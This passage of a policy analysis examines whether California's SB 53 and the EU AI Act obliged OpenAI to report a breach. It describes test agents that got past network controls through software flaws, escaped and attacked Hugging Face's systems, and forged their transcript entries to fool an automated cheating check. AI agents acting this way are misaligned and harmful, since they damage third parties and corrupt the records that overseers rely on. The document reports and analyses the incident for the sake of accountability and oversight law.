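Only SB 53's deception category could apply to the breach, because the others require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July, when little about the breach was public, and the August reports change some of the answers.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that they had put considerable effort into falsifying their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than a person. But OpenAI ran the scorer, so there is a good argument that the deception was directed at the developer.

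The deception must also have been meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it is less clear that it was. The agents got past the network controls by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. They forged transcript entries to get past a check for cheating that OpenAI had not in fact set up. A court might still accept that trying to corrupt the record of an agent's actions is an attempt to subvert monitoring, whatever the agent's reason.

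The behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition was probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to elicit forged records or an attack on a real company. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only behaviour that the evaluation was designed to elicit.

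Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody, caused limited financial loss and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. However, METR found that the agents achieved things together that similar agents working alone probably could not have, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

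By September, the case for a duty to report was stronger than in July but still open to serious doubt. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had already given the state's decision at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local's account of the hearing does not give his reasoning on each condition, and he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports.

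If the law had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after the company connected its agents with the breach. The report would have needed to contain much less than OpenAI had already published, so the public lost little information through the state's decision in this case. The decision matters more as a precedent, because another developer with a similar incident can now cite it as a reason not to report.

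### The attorney general and calls to change SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. Mission Local does not say which law he is relying on. A case against OpenAI for failing to report would be difficult after Snow's statement. Bonta could more plausibly examine whether OpenAI followed its own published safety framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable, or whether it made misleading statements about risk. KQED notes that OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with Bonta. That agreement could give him another ground if it contains relevant promises.

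He could use his investigation to answer the questions METR agreed not to ask. He can demand internal messages about the alerts of May and June, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's invitation. He appears to have announced no findings or penalty by early December 2026.

OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for a stronger SB 53, though Mission Local does not mention any specific amendments they proposed. They had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

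Wiener has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from a few messages in May to an attack in July. But an auditor already familiar with OpenAI's systems could have started work without waiting for the company to agree to terms. The legislature has not adopted the state's November recommendations.

### How the EU treated the breach

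OpenAI also informed the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act already applied in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until August.

Hennis doubts that OpenAI owed this report. Herbosch and co-author Hannes Bastians think it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. A future incident might lack at least two features of this breach. The breach damaged another company's systems, which brings it closer to the Act's list of harms than if OpenAI had stopped the escape inside its own network. It also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had put on the market, although the version under test had fewer safeguards.

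The Act would be harder to apply to an incident that involved only an unreleased model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that it has no reporting duty for such a model, however capable. The research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so without GPT-5.6 Sol the attack might have been almost as serious and the duty to report it much weaker.

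The disagreement has already affected another case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

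The AI Office could request information without first settling the question. On 29 August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests to developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

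The EU therefore responded more effectively than California, whose Office of Emergency Services could not demand more information. However, the Commission has not published the answers, and its powers over unreleased models remain open to dispute.

### What the law required at each stage

One breach cannot show how often developers discover similar incidents and stay silent. Hugging Face detected this attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the public might never have heard about it. The case also cannot show whether a legal duty would have produced a fuller account than OpenAI gave voluntarily. It provides little evidence about high-risk systems such as medical or hiring software, whose victims rarely have their own logs.

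| Stage | What happened | What the law required | What the companies chose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | OpenAI had transcripts and alerts, and Hugging Face had a log of the attack | SB 53 has no general duty to log a model's behaviour | Keep most of these records |
| Preservation | OpenAI saved the package service's storage, the message board and the model's weights | SB 53 has no preservation rule, but a likely lawsuit or investigation can create a duty | Save evidence from 5 July, before the breach |
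| Report to California | The state concluded that the breach was below the threshold | No report, on the state's reading | OpenAI told unnamed government authorities about the breach |
| Report to the EU | OpenAI informed the AI Office | Disputed | Inform the AI Office despite the doubt |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | No general duty to announce an AI incident, though data-breach law can require notices | Publish detailed technical accounts |
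| Outside access | METR investigated at OpenAI, and the AI Office requested information | The AI Act lets the Commission request information | Admit METR, on terms that OpenAI agreed |
| Enforcement | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Depends on the legal basis, which is unclear | OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 |
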